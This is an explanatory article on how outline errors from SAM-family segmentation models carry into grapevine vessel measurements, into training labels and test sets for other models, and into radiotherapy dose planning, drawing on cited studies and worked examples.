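Each pixel in the public grapevine scans is 0.635 micrometres wide, so a vessel with a radius of 10 pixels is about 13 micrometres across. A scan at higher magnification would put more pixels across each vessel and reduce the percentage error, but it would usually cover less of the plant.

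The Dice score also doesn't show whether an outline is too large, too small or off-centre. If the model draws the vessel with a radius of 9 pixels instead of 10, Dice is again 0.90, but the calculated flow capacity is 34% too low. If it draws a circle of the right size about 1.6 pixels off-centre, Dice is still 0.90, but the area and flow capacity are both correct.

Some serious errors barely affect the overlap. Suppose the model merges two touching vessels, each with a radius of 10 pixels, into one region, and the software treats that region as a single round tube. Every pixel has the right class, so the class's IoU is perfect, and the total area is correct. But the software counts one vessel instead of two and calculates twice the true flow capacity, because one wide tube carries more water than two narrow ones with the same total area. It therefore matters that SAM 3 separates individual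 vessels, which can't be checked with a score for pixel classes alone.

### Why measuring more vessels may not help

Scientists usually measure many vessels and average the results, which reduces some errors but not others. Suppose every measured radius contains a shared bias $b$, plus a random error $e_i$ that differs from vessel to vessel and averages zero in the long run. For $n$ vessels, the error in the average radius is:

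$$b + \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \cdots + e_n}{n}$$

The random errors partly cancel. If they are independent and typically about one pixel, they typically shift the average over 400 vessels by about 0.05 pixels, because their effect shrinks with the square root of the number of vessels. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias, so if the model draws every vessel's outline one pixel too far out, the average radius is one pixel too large however many vessels the laboratory measures.

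Even random errors don't fully cancel when calculating flow. Suppose the model draws half of the 10-pixel vessels one pixel too wide and half one pixel too narrow. The average radius is correct, but the vessels drawn too wide appear to carry 46% too much and those drawn too narrow only 34% too little. The calculated total flow capacity is therefore 6% too large, and measuring more vessels won't reduce this error.

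Replacing several annotators with one model can make bias harder to see. If one person tends to draw outside the edge and another inside it, their measurements disagree and the problem shows. If a model always draws outside the edge, its errors all go in the same direction, so no disagreement reveals the bias. Every laboratory that uses the same fine-tuned checkpoint may share that bias.

A test can report the error in the final measurement as well as the overlap. *MIT разработала ИИ-модель для рентгена, снизив ошибку совмещения с КТ* (2026), a trade-press article, describes such a test of FleXray, a medical X-ray model from outside the SAM family. FleXray's mean Dice score across eight datasets was 0.875. Its developers also used its masks to measure the Cobb angle, the standard measure of how far a spine curves sideways. The mean absolute error was 5.13 degrees, compared with 6.38 for a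 competing model.

The angle error is more useful to a doctor than the Dice score, but it still mixes bias with random error. If one model measures the angle 5 degrees too high in every patient, and another measures it 5 degrees too high in half the patients and 5 degrees too low in the rest, both have a mean absolute error of 5 degrees. Only the second gives the right average for a large group. To distinguish them, developers would need to publish the mean signed error, in which errors in opposite directions cancel.

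### Objects that SAM outlines badly

A shared bias is more likely when a model's errors depend on an object's appearance. *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Konz and colleagues, 2024; presented at the WACV computer vision conference in 2026) examines two properties that make objects difficult for SAM. One is a dense, branching shape, termed tree-likeness, and the other is a texture similar to that of the surroundings.

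They measured tree-likeness in two ways. The contour pixel rate (CPR) is the share of an object's pixels that lie close to its edge:

$$\text{CPR} = \frac{\text{object pixels fewer than 5 steps from the background}}{\text{all object pixels}}$$

A solid square of 100 by 100 pixels has a CPR of 0.15, while a branch eight pixels wide has a CPR of 1 because all of its pixels are near an edge.

The other measure, DoGD, compares how evenly the object is spread at large and small scales. Zhang and colleagues slide a square window over the reference mask and calculate how mixed each window is. If a share $p$ of the window belongs to the object, the mixture is $2p(1-p)$, which is zero for a window of only object or only background and 0.5 for an even mix. They calculate how much this value varies between windows 127 pixels wide, then subtract how much it varies between windows three pixels wide. In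 a dense network of branches, the large windows all look alike while the small ones differ, so DoGD is low. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula and results agree.)

For texture, they used features from a neural network to measure how easily an object can be told apart from its background. They call this textural separability.

To test the effect of shape alone, the researchers took outlines of retinal blood vessels and roads and filled the object and background with different textures. They gave each model a tight box around the object and combined its masks for seven pairs of textures by majority vote. They then calculated the rank correlation between tree-likeness and IoU, which is 1 if the objects rank in the same order on both measures and −1 if the order is reversed. The correlation averaged −0.92 for CPR and 0.84 for DoGD over six versions of SAM,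 SAM 2 and HQ-SAM. Both results mean that masks tended to be worse for more tree-like objects. HQ-SAM showed the same pattern, although it was designed for thin structures.

Both properties also predicted performance on real photographs. When analysing shape in these photographs, however, Zhang and colleagues grouped objects with similar IoU scores, usually five to a group, and analysed the groups. This removes much of the scatter between individual objects, so the correlations probably overstate how well anyone could predict a single failure. The researchers also gave the model an advantage by always keeping the best of its candidate masks, which a pipeline can't do without a reference mask.

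Their explanation is that when an object is tree-like, most of the patches SAM's image encoder works on contain mainly edges, so the model treats the object as a texture and breaks it into pieces. The correlations fit this explanation but don't prove it.

Fine-tuning did not solve the problem, even when the researchers trained on the most difficult cases. Zhang and colleagues claim that difficult objects remain difficult after fine-tuning. This doesn't necessarily conflict with SYNAPS-I, where fine-tuning made a failing model usable, because a model can improve greatly on average while still doing worse on difficult objects than on others. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test SAM 3.

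The result on texture is more relevant to the grapevine scans than the result on shape, because a vessel in cross-section is a compact blob. A water-filled vessel may blend into the wet tissue around it, while an air-filled one usually stands out. The same model could therefore make different errors before and after a vessel dries.

### When a bias looks like a discovery

A constant bias does limited harm in a comparison. If a model draws every vessel one pixel too wide in both wet and dry plants, the difference between their average radii is still correct. The comparison becomes unreliable when the bias changes with the condition under study.

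Suppose every vessel in a petiole has a radius of 10 pixels throughout a drought. The model outlines air-filled vessels correctly but makes the radius of water-filled ones one pixel too large, because their edges are faint. The average measured radius is then 11 pixels at the start, when every vessel holds water, and 10 at the end, when every vessel holds air. A researcher would conclude that drought had narrowed the vessels by 9%, although their size never changed.

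A control group would make this false finding more convincing. Vessels in a well-watered petiole would stay full and still measure 11 pixels, so the apparent narrowing would occur only in the dry petiole. Measuring more vessels would reduce the random error and make the difference look more certain.

The error would also make the plant seem more resistant to drought than it is. When half the vessels have filled with air, the petiole has lost 50% of its flow capacity. But the masks overstate the capacity of the vessels that still hold water by 46%, so the calculated loss is only 41%.

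No published study appears to have measured a false finding of this kind with a SAM-family model, so the risk is plausible but its frequency is unknown. To test for it, an expert could outline some vessels from both early and late scans without seeing the model's masks. Researchers could then calculate the model's mean signed error in radius separately for water-filled and air-filled vessels. If the two errors differ, part of any apparent change in the plant comes from the model. The public grapevine masks label both types of vessel, so researchers could use them for a first check, as long as they use only cross-sections that the model didn't train on.

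## Training labels drawn by a model: errors that enter other models

The grapevine models were trained on masks that experts drew by hand. A cheaper method is to have a SAM-family model draw the training masks, have people or other models check them, and train a new model on the result. The new model is often small enough to run on a camera, so the finished product no longer contains SAM, but errors the checkers missed can remain in the new model's weights.

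Researchers call such labels pseudo-labels. *Exploring SAM Supervision for Fine-Grained UAV Target Segmentation under Data Scarcity* (2026), which trains a small network on SAM 3's output, writes the process like this:

$$\hat{y}_j = \Phi_{\text{SAM3}}(x_j), \qquad f_\theta : x \to \hat{y}$$

Here $x_j$ is an image, $\Phi_{\text{SAM3}}$ is the labelling process, $\hat{y}_j$ is the mask it produces, and $f_\theta$ is the new network. The correct mask doesn't appear in either formula, so training pushes the network towards SAM 3's mask whether or not that mask is right.

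### How Meta labelled SAM 3's training images

SAM 3 itself learned largely from labels of this kind. Carion and colleagues call their labelling system a data engine. In its mature form it has five steps:

1. A model proposes short noun phrases for an image, including some for things that are not in it.
2. The current version of SAM 3 draws masks for each phrase.
3. A checker accepts or rejects each mask. An acceptable mask matches the phrase and has no holes or missing parts.
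4. A checker decides whether the accepted masks cover every object that fits the phrase.
5. If some are missing, a person adds or fixes masks by clicking in a browser tool that runs the original SAM.

At first, people did all the checking, and SAM 2 drew the masks from a detector's boxes. The developers trained the first version of SAM 3 on the resulting 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. They then used the human checkers' decisions to fine-tune Llama 3.2, a Meta language model that also accepts images, into two "AI verifiers", one for each check. The mask verifier receives a view of the object in its surroundings and an enlarged view with the mask on top, then picks one of five answers. Over the next two phases, the developers retrained SAM 3 thirteen times on the growing data. They ended up with 52 million masks that people or AI verifiers had checked and 1.4 billion that no person had checked.

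They timed four ways of labelling food and drink, a subject on which they had trained neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers for this test:

| Seconds per image and phrase | Object present | Object absent | Typical mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person draws every mask | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| A person starts from SAM 3's masks | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| Data engine with human checkers | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| Data engine with AI verifiers | 152 | 6 | 23 |

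The full engine is almost four times as fast as drawing by hand. But 88.5% of the phrases in the typical mix name something absent, and these account for about 86% of the time saved. When there is an object to outline, the engine cuts the time by about a third.

The AI verifiers agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. To measure this, the developers took cases that several people had checked, set one person's answer aside, and treated the majority of the others as correct. On mask checks, the AI verifier agreed with the majority 77.7% of the time, and the person whose answer was set aside agreed 75% of the time. On the check for missing objects, the figures were 81.1% for the verifier and 81.8% for the person.

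This comparison can't reveal a mistake that most checkers make. A mask whose outline is one pixel too far out still matches its phrase and has no holes, so people will probably accept it, and so will a verifier trained on their decisions.

The engine does more to correct false recognition. When SAM 3 masks something that isn't in the image, the developers can add the phrase that prompted the mask to the training data as a negative example. In a trial, adding 30 such phrases per image raised agreement on whether an object was present from 0.44 to 0.68, on a scale from −1 to 1. A new model can therefore avoid its predecessor's errors if another source identifies them first.

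### Random errors and consistent errors

The difference between random error and bias, which matters for X-ray measurements, also matters for training. Suppose a network estimates the probability $p$ that a pixel belongs to the object, and a share $q$ of the training labels for similar pixels say that it does. With cross-entropy, a common training loss, the average penalty is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

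This is lowest when $p = q$. If outlines vary at random and 30% of them spill over the pixels just outside an object's true edge, the network learns a probability of 0.3 for those pixels. That is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the network correctly leaves them out. If a labelling model draws every outline one pixel too wide, $q$ is 1 for those pixels, and the new network also draws its outlines too wide, even if it is trained on more labels with the same fault.

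Kimhi, Rivlin and Baskin (2024), in *Sfumato Supervision*, tested this by damaging good training masks in one way at a time. They trained the same type of network on each version and scored it on undamaged masks, using average precision (AP) out of 100:

| Training masks | AP, all objects | AP, small objects |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 30.1 | 16.4 |
| Enlarged or shrunk at random | 28.2 | 13.2 |
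| Always enlarged | 22.9 | 6.2 |
| Always shrunk | 20.9 | 5.7 |

Random errors lowered scores by about two points, and consistent errors lowered them by seven to nine. In the paper's repeated runs of other tests, scores typically varied by less than one point, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

SAM's errors are at least partly consistent. Liu, Price and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-aware Fine-tuning of Segmentation Foundation Models*, describe the errors in its pseudo-labels as "systematic and predictable" and find them especially near boundaries. They used human-drawn masks to train a module that corrects SAM's masks. Where the module's output differed from SAM's, they treated the label as doubtful and gave it less weight in training. If a module can learn to correct SAM's errors, a model trained on SAM's masks can presumably learn to reproduce them.

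Discarding labels with low confidence may not help much. Liu and colleagues found that SAM was often confident about wrong regions and that its separate outputs agreed on them. They link this to SAM's training, which included several rounds on its own labels.

People make consistent errors too. *Benchmarking a Benchmark* (2023) examined a relabelled version of COCO and concluded that the annotators' style affected how trained models outlined partly hidden objects.

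SAM can also repair poor human labels. *Sam-Correction* (2026) used it to correct medical masks and outperformed existing methods overall. On the worst labels for a set of lung scans, however, another method came closer to the clean masks. The paper suggests that SAM works less well when the original outline departs too far from the texture in the image.

### Training on SAM's labels or on people's

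Faria, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *SAM3-Assisted Training of Lightweight YOLO Models for Precision Pig Farming*, compared expert labels with model labels directly, using boxes instead of masks. They trained two groups of small YOLOv8 detectors on 1,364 images of pigs, one with boxes drawn by experts and the other with boxes that SAM 3 returned for the word "Pig". They tested both groups against expert boxes on 426 other images.

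The largest of the three detectors scored 91.7 AP when trained on expert labels and 79.4 when trained on SAM 3's labels, 1.3 points below SAM 3's own score of 80.7. The same network scored 12.3 points higher with expert labels, so SAM 3's labels limited its accuracy. Some of the gap may come from different labeling conventions, since SAM 3 and an expert may draw the box around a half-hidden pig differently.

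The results were worst in farrowing pens, where piglets pile on top of one another or lie behind metal bars. A smaller detector trained on SAM 3's boxes scored 56.7 AP there, which Faria and colleagues attribute to errors passed on from the labels. Their abstract reports that detection in uncrowded pens exceeds 99% at a loose overlap threshold, comparable to human labels, but their table gives 96.3% and 97.1% for two of the four uncrowded scenes. The table has no scores by scene for detectors trained on expert labels.

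*Can Unsupervised Segmentation Reduce Annotation Costs for Video Semantic Segmentation?* (Some and Namboodiri, 2025) found a much smaller loss of accuracy on Cityscapes, a collection of short driving videos with one hand-labelled frame per clip. SAM 2 carried the masks from that frame to frames about 0.6 seconds earlier and later. A network trained only on SAM 2's masks reached a mean IoU of 74.8 out of 100, compared with 75.7 for one trained on the hand-labelled frames.

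But each of those SAM 2 masks started from a mask drawn by a person, who had already found and named the object. SAM 2 only tracks objects it has been given, so it doesn't label a pedestrian who first appears after the hand-labelled frame. The researchers tried filling such gaps with another model's predictions and retraining, but the results were worse than when they left the gaps unfilled.

Kimhi and colleagues also varied the prompts they gave SAM 2. When they used tight boxes from the reference labels, a network trained on SAM 2's masks scored 30.9 AP, the same as one trained on the reference masks. When they used only a point at the centre of each object, the score fell to 26.2. With only a point, SAM 2 often outlined just part of a large object.

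Together, these experiments suggest that SAM's labels work well when someone has already located each object, and less well when the model has to find the objects itself. *IndoorCrowd* (2026), which compared SAM 3's labels with human ones on 620 video frames, is consistent with this. The matched masks overlapped well, with IoUs of 0.80 to 0.87, but in the most crowded scene SAM 3 returned 3,596 masks for 2,128 people, and only 52% of the masks were correct. The paper still recommends SAM 3 as a starting point for human correction, because deleting a false mask is easy. A team that skipped the correction would train its model on about 1,700 false masks from that scene.

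AI verifiers can do some of this cleaning. Carion and colleagues fine-tuned a model on food and drink, using SAM 3's labels unchecked, checked by AI verifiers, or checked and corrected by people. The unchecked labels helped only a little. The AI-checked labels eventually matched the human-checked ones when the developers mixed in an equal amount of high-quality general data. Without that data they stayed further behind, mainly because they missed objects. All three sets began with SAM 3's masks, so the experiment provides little evidence about outline errors that human checkers also accept.

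### SAMRS: an early dataset of SAM-made masks

*SAMRS* (2023) applied this approach to remote sensing, the study of the ground from satellites and aircraft. The field had large datasets for object detection but few with detailed masks. *SAMRS* tested which prompts suited SAM best, then used SAM to add masks to existing detection datasets. The resulting dataset was larger than any previous high-resolution segmentation dataset in the field. The paper proposed using it to train networks that would later learn a specific task from a small number of labelled images.

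The conditions here were favourable for SAM, because the detection datasets already recorded each object's location and class. But SAM drew the outlines, so any consistent error in them could carry over to every network trained on the dataset.

*ALPS* (2024), a labelling and pre-training scheme by other researchers in the same field, uses both SAMRS and SAM. SAM predicts new masks and supplies the image features for each one. If SAM draws some type of object too wide, its new masks are likely to repeat the error already in SAMRS, in which case combining the two sources would not cancel it.

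### When the test masks have the same fault

Suppose a square roof measures 20 by 20 pixels, and SAM's mask extends one pixel too far on every side, making it 22 by 22. A team trains model A on masks with this error, and A reproduces it exactly. Model B, from another team, outlines the roof correctly.

If SAM also drew the test masks, A scores an IoU of 1 and B scores 400/484, or 0.83. Against the real roof, A scores 0.83 and B scores 1. A customer who relied on the SAM-drawn test would buy the worse model, and the test results would not reveal the error.

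Kimhi and colleagues measured a milder case with human labels and called it the "Noisy Validation Illusion". COCO's original outlines are coarser than those in LVIS, a later relabelling of the same photographs. They compared a network trained on COCO's original masks with one trained on reference masks based mostly on LVIS. The COCO-trained network scored higher when tested on COCO's masks (29.8 AP to 28.3) but lower when tested on the reference masks (30.5 to 30.9). The second gap is small, but the order also reversed for two other types of network.

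The pig study nearly had the same problem. SAM 3 labelled both the training images and the 340 validation images used during training, so scores on the validation images could measure only how well a detector copied SAM 3. The study found the 12-point gap because its final test used expert boxes.

Even SA-Co/Gold, SAM 3's most careful benchmark, is only partly independent of SAM 3. Three people annotated its phrases without seeing SAM 3's output, so they decided for themselves which objects to mark. But they drew the masks by clicking in the original SAM, which may share some outline errors with SAM 3.

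### What an independent test set costs

The remedy is to have people draw the test masks without seeing the labelling model's output, preferably with a tool from outside the SAM family. This is slow. Detailed hand annotation of Cityscapes took an average of 90 minutes per image. At that rate, 500 test images would take 750 hours, or 2,250 hours if three people labelled each one, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. Street scenes are unusually detailed, so many other datasets would take less time.

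There are good reasons to have more than one person label the same data, because annotators disagree. On part of SA-Co/Gold, Carion and colleagues scored annotators against each other, using their combined measure of recognition and location. Randomly chosen pairs scored 55.5 out of 100, while the best-matching pair for each phrase averaged 76.2. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous phrases. Even Meta found three sets of annotations too costly for the whole benchmark, so the phrases for absent objects have only one label each.

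A smaller test can still catch a fault that affects every outline. If a labelling model always draws one pixel too wide and a careful person is off by about one pixel at random, 50 hand-drawn objects are enough to show the difference. A fault that depends on the scene is harder to find. Only 37 of the 426 test images in the pig study showed farrowing pens, and a small random sample could easily have included too few of them to reveal the problem.

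A test set made by correcting a model's masks isn't independent of that model, because the proposed masks influence what people mark. When Carion and colleagues gave video annotators SAM 3's proposals, those annotators marked 9% more objects than annotators who started from nothing, though they took 40% longer. The proposals were useful there, but in a test set they could also lead annotators to repeat the model's mistakes.

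### Tracing the error after the labelling model is gone

In the pig study, SAM 3 took about 1.2 seconds per image on the researchers' computer, while the small detectors took 6 to 15 milliseconds. A farm would therefore install only the small detector. If it miscounts piglets, the farmer sees a wrong number and the system's log shows the detector's boxes, with no reference to SAM 3 in either.

An integrator that made its own labels can check them by having someone box the piglets by hand in training images of crowded pens, then comparing the result with the stored SAM 3 labels. If the labels and the installed detector miss the same kind of piglet, the labels are the likely source. An integrator that bought the dataset, or downloaded a detector someone else had trained, may not know that SAM 3 was involved. Even if Meta fixed the weakness in its next release, detectors already on farms would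 not change until each integrator made new labels and retrained.

Apart from any legal duty to document data, a record that made this tracing possible would have to describe individual masks, since one dataset often mixes several sources. Part of SAM 3's own training data combines masks from older datasets with masks that SAM 2 drew from boxes. For each mask, the record would need to include:

- **The model and exact checkpoint that drew it.** "SAM 3" is too vague for Meta's own data, because the model changed thirteen times during labelling.
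- **The prompt, its source and the confidence threshold.** Faria and colleagues report the word "Pig" and a threshold of 0.4, which they chose so as to miss fewer animals at the cost of more false boxes.
- **Who or what checked it, and whether anyone changed it.** The set that Meta calls high-quality includes masks checked by people and masks checked only by AI verifiers.
- **Any earlier dataset or model it came from.** This would show whether a proposed test set has the same origin as the training set.

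The error of the dataset as a whole would also need to be measured against independently drawn masks, with the direction of the error and separate results for difficult scenes. If someone later found a fault in one checkpoint, the dataset's owner could then list the affected masks and warn the people who had trained on them. Without such a record, each integrator would have to discover the fault from its own product's mistakes.

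## Radiotherapy planning: from a wrong outline to a wrong dose

In radiotherapy, software aims radiation at whatever lies inside the tumour outline, so an error in the outline can become an error in the treatment. A clinician has to approve the outlines before treatment begins, a safeguard that the grapevine pipeline appears to lack.

### From a scan to a treatment

Planning usually starts with a CT scan, a 3D X-ray image made up of small blocks called voxels. Clinicians outline the clinical target volume, the tumour plus nearby tissue that may contain cancer cells. They also outline the organs at risk, healthy structures such as the spinal cord that radiation could damage. Software can draw a first version of these outlines.

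The planning program then expands the clinical target by a safety margin, often 5 to 10 mm for prostate cancer, to allow for movement and positioning errors. This larger region is the planning target volume. A planner sets a dose for it, measured in gray (Gy), and dose limits for the organs. An optimiser then searches for beam shapes and intensities that come close to meeting all these goals. In simplified form, it minimises

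$$w_T\sum_{i \in \text{target}} (D_i - D_{\text{prescribed}})^2 + w_O\sum_{j \in \text{organ}} \max(0,\; D_j - D_{\text{limit}})^2$$

Here $D_i$ is the dose in voxel $i$, and the weights $w_T$ and $w_O$ set how much each goal counts. The outlines determine which voxels belong to each sum. If a mask puts a healthy voxel in the target, the optimiser pushes its dose towards the full target dose. If a mask leaves out part of the spinal cord, the formula does not limit the dose there.

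After clinical staff approve the plan, a machine delivers the dose in sessions called fractions, for example 35 fractions of 2 Gy. Most treatments use the same outlines throughout, so an outline error affects every session. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff take a new scan at each session and update the outlines while the patient waits on the table.

### Specialised models in hospitals, foundation models in research

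Hospitals mostly use specialised models. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) says that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the British health service, approved nine automatic outlining products in September 2023. The approval requires a health professional to review the results. Limbus, a commercial product, uses networks that each outline a specific part of the body. AutoContour, another commercial product, uses convolutional networks trained on organs of the head, neck, chest, abdomen and pelvis. Innolitics' *AutoContour (RADAC V5)*, which summarises the product's US regulatory filing, gives mean Dice scores on CT scans of 0.91 for large structures, 0.86 for medium ones and 0.75 for small ones.

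The main foundation models for 3D scans still appear to be research tools. MedSAM2 is SAM 2 fine-tuned on medical images and videos, and SAM-Med3D extends SAM's design to 3D scans. nnInteractive accepts similar prompts but uses a convolutional network. *On the Robustness of Foundational 3D Medical Image Segmentation Models* (Chattopadhyay, Demir and Niethammer, 2026) mentions "growing clinical adoption" of promptable models but names no hospital that uses one to treat patients.

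A hospital could install an open model itself, but the Royal College of Radiologists warns that open-source tools lack the CE mark for medical devices, may need regulatory approval before clinical use, and depend on skilled staff. Nearly all the evidence on dose so far comes from specialised models. It shows how a wrong outline affects the later stages of planning, whichever model drew it, but not how often a foundation model would draw one.

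### What two millimetres can do

Suppose a tumour is a sphere with a radius of 20 mm, and a model outlines it with a radius of 22 mm. The outlined volume is 33% too large, because 1.1³ is 1.331, and the Dice score is 0.86. With a 5 mm margin, the planning target has a radius of 27 mm instead of 25 mm. The plan is therefore optimised to deliver the full dose to about 17 cubic centimetres of extra tissue.

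If the model instead draws the tumour's edge 2 mm too far inward, the 5 mm margin still covers the whole tumour when the patient is perfectly positioned. But only 3 mm remain for movement, so the tumour's edge may receive too little dose on days when the tumour shifts more than that.

For an organ at risk, the effect depends on how steeply the dose falls at its edge. If the outline is wrong by a small distance $\delta$, the dose recorded at the edge changes by roughly

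$$\Delta D \approx \left|\frac{dD}{dx}\right|\,\delta$$

Outline errors with the same Dice score can have different effects on the recorded dose. A 2 mm error changes it by 6 Gy where the dose falls by 3 Gy per millimetre, but by only 0.1 Gy where the dose falls by 0.05 Gy per millimetre.

The Royal College therefore advises reviewers to concentrate on places where the dose falls steeply. It says stereotactic radiotherapy, which delivers very high doses in a few sessions, needs millimetre accuracy. Daily imaging has also allowed hospitals to use smaller margins, which offer less protection against outline errors.

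### Comparing Dice with dose

Of studies that present an automatic outlining model, 99.1% report geometric scores such as Dice but only 23.1% report the effect on dose, according to a count cited in *Analyzing the Relationship between Dose and Geometric Agreement Metrics for Auto-Contouring* (Marquez, Wooten and colleagues, 2024). Their own study covers 287 patients with head and neck cancer. Software had outlined the organs at risk, and staff had corrected the outlines before planning the treatment. The researchers applied each patient's planned dose to both the software's outlines and the corrected ones, and compared 4,995 pairs.

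Differences in Dice explained only 9% of the variation in the difference in maximum dose (R² = 0.09). This is partly because 57% of the pairs showed no dose difference, as staff had used the automatic outline unchanged. But when the researchers kept only pairs whose doses differed by at least 1 Gy, differences in Dice explained even less of the variation, 6%.

Two of their patients show that the Dice score can be a poor guide to dose error. An automatic outline of a brain had a Dice score of 0.99, but its maximum dose differed by 8 Gy from that of the corrected outline because its lower edge extended into a region of higher dose. An outline of a cochlea, part of the inner ear, had a Dice score of 0.61, but the maximum dose differed by 0.31 Gy because the dose was low throughout the area.

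A high Dice score was still a good sign on average, since fewer organs with high scores had dose differences of 2 Gy or more. Of the 229 organs with a difference that large, 223 lay within 2.5 cm of the planning target. Marquez and colleagues say a second group of 91 patients from four institutions validated their findings, but in that group only 32 of the 53 organs with large differences were that close. A reviewer who checked only the outlines of organs within 2.5 cm of the target would have missed 40% of the organs with large differences in the second group.

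The comparison also missed any error that staff failed to notice, because the error was in both outlines and so the study counted it as agreement.

Other studies mostly find small average effects. *Evaluating deep learning auto-contouring for lung radiation therapy* reviewed 40 studies, eight of which reported effects on dose. Six of those eight tested for statistical significance, and none of the six found a clinically significant difference. Tests of average differences can miss a serious error in one patient. Marquez and colleagues, for example, found no significant average difference in the data that contained the 8 Gy error.

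Where an outline is wrong can matter more than its overall score. In *A combined automatic organ at risk contouring and synthetic Computed Tomography solution*, a study of pelvic radiotherapy, outlines of the bowel region had a mean Dice score of 0.91, and mean dose differences were 1 Gy or less for most organs. But the near-maximum dose to the bowel region differed by more than 2 Gy on average, and the difference depended strongly on how far down the outline extended.

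### Why a good new plan can hide the error

Marquez and colleagues kept each treatment plan fixed and changed only the outline used to measure the dose. In a hospital, a wrong outline also changes the plan. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) tested both situations, using nine patients for each of two oncologists.

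The researchers first made a plan for a reference outline that three experts had agreed on. It delivered at least 70 Gy to 95% of the planning target. When they measured the same plan on targets based on Limbus outlines that the oncologists had edited, the minimum dose to 95% of the target averaged 59 Gy for one oncologist and 67 Gy for the other. On targets based on hand-drawn outlines, it averaged 46 and 57 Gy. When they made a new plan for each outline, all the averages rose to between 69 and 71 Gy.

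The study appears to score each new plan on the outline it was built for, and an optimiser can usually cover a wrong outline just as well as a correct one, so the results don't show that replanning makes outline errors harmless. To find out whether the prostate would receive enough radiation, researchers would need to build the plan on the wrong outline and measure the dose inside the correct one.

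The scores from the fixed plan can also be misleading, because an outline that misses part of a tumour can make the coverage look better than it is. In one patient, the edited outline had a lower Dice score than the hand-drawn one (0.79 against 0.84) but appeared to receive more dose (65 Gy against 62 Gy). The edited outlines tended to be too small in the middle of the prostate, so a larger share of the outlined area lay inside the high-dose region.

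### Small islands outside the tumour

A mask can also contain a false island, a separate patch of pixels far from the real tumour. According to its developers, the 2023 SAM sometimes adds small islands like this. *Impact of random outliers in auto-segmented targets on radiotherapy treatment plans* (Poel, Rüfenacht and colleagues, 2022) measured how such islands affect the dose, using specialised models for glioblastoma, a type of brain cancer.

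In one study, researchers trained five models on scans from 80 patients and tested them on 20 others. They also made a sixth set of masks by combining the five models' masks by majority vote. Each patient had a single tumour, but 56 of the 120 planning targets contained at least one island (a disconnected region). The islands averaged about one cubic centimetre and lay 38.5 mm from the main target.

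The researchers selected five affected targets and made two versions of each, one with the island and one without. They adjusted the second version so that both had the same Dice score against a target drawn by hand, then optimised a plan for each. Although the Dice scores were equal, removing the island brought the dose closer to the reference plan in all five cases. The share of points that matched the reference plan, within a combined tolerance of 3% of the dose and 3 mm, rose by 10.5% on average. The island did not reduce the dose to the tumour, but it tended to increase the dose to healthy tissue between the tumour and the island, where the local increase can reach a few dozen gray.

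The optimiser also kept some of the smallest errors from affecting the dose. Poel and colleagues added artificial islands to one patient's target in 61 scenarios. Islands under about 10 cubic millimetres received no extra dose, because they contributed too little to the total the optimiser was minimising.

A person would probably notice a large island during an inspection, as Poel and colleagues acknowledge. The results may also differ with other planning software or settings. They are still useful for a hospital that plans to automate more of the work, since removing a manual step also removes a chance to notice an island.

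### Imprecise prompts in 3D models

Promptable models add another source of error, because moving a box by even one pixel can produce a very different mask. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested whether two 3D medical models can recover from a rough mask used as a prompt. Such a mask could come from another model, an outline transferred from an earlier scan, or the model's own previous attempt.

They used 30 abdominal CT scans with reference masks for 13 structures, including the liver, kidneys, gallbladder and aorta. Neither nnInteractive nor SAM-Med3D had trained on these scans. The researchers damaged the reference masks in four ways and gave the results to the models as prompts:

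- They enlarged the mask by 1 to 8 voxels in every direction.
- They shrank it by 1 to 8 voxels.
- They hollowed it out, keeping only a shell 1 to 8 voxels thick.
- They shifted it by up to 3 voxels along each axis, without changing its shape.

Both models did worse as the prompts became less accurate. Shrunken prompts reduced performance more than enlarged ones, and hollow prompts reduced it least. nnInteractive tended to draw organs too large from enlarged masks and too small from shrunken ones, but it filled in the hollow masks. The position of the prompt's edge therefore seems to matter more than how much of the organ the prompt covers.

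Errors in the prompt affected large organs less. The liver's Dice score hardly fell when the researchers enlarged or shrank the prompt by up to five voxels, while scores for the spleen, kidneys and gallbladder fell faster. Scores also fell more for the pancreas and aorta, with their irregular and tubular shapes. Size explains part of this. Reducing a sphere's radius from 50 voxels to 45 leaves 73% of its volume, but reducing it from 10 to 5 leaves only 12.5%.

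With unaltered prompts, nnInteractive was more accurate than SAM-Med3D on every organ, but its scores fell faster as the prompts got worse. When the researchers shifted the prompts, SAM-Med3D stayed stable for most organs, while nnInteractive lost more accuracy on small or irregular structures such as the adrenal glands and oesophagus. The researchers helped SAM-Med3D by cropping each scan around the organ first. Clinicians wouldn't normally do this, so SAM-Med3D might be less stable in a hospital.

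The experiment used only artificial errors and did not measure dose. The undamaged prompt was also the correct answer, which no clinician has at the start. But the models did follow wrong edges, which is a concern when a model refines its own outline over several rounds, because a wrong edge in one round can become the prompt for the next.

### Do clinicians correct the errors?

There is good evidence that review improves automatic outlines. Arjmandi and colleagues compared prostate outlines that two oncologists drew by hand with Limbus outlines that they edited at least two months later:

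| Prostate outline | Dice with reference, first oncologist | Dice with reference, second oncologist | Dice between the two oncologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limbus, unedited | 0.74 | 0.74 | – |
| Limbus, edited | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Editing improved the outlines and made the two oncologists agree much more closely. But their edited outlines were less accurate than their hand-drawn ones, so some of that agreement probably came from both leaving the same errors in place. For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, which have clearer edges, the edited outlines were generally at least as good as the hand-drawn ones. The experts also drew the reference outlines by hand, which may have favoured the manual method, and two oncologists are a small sample.

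Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. Anchoring is a related problem, in which the first outline a person sees influences where they think the edge should be.

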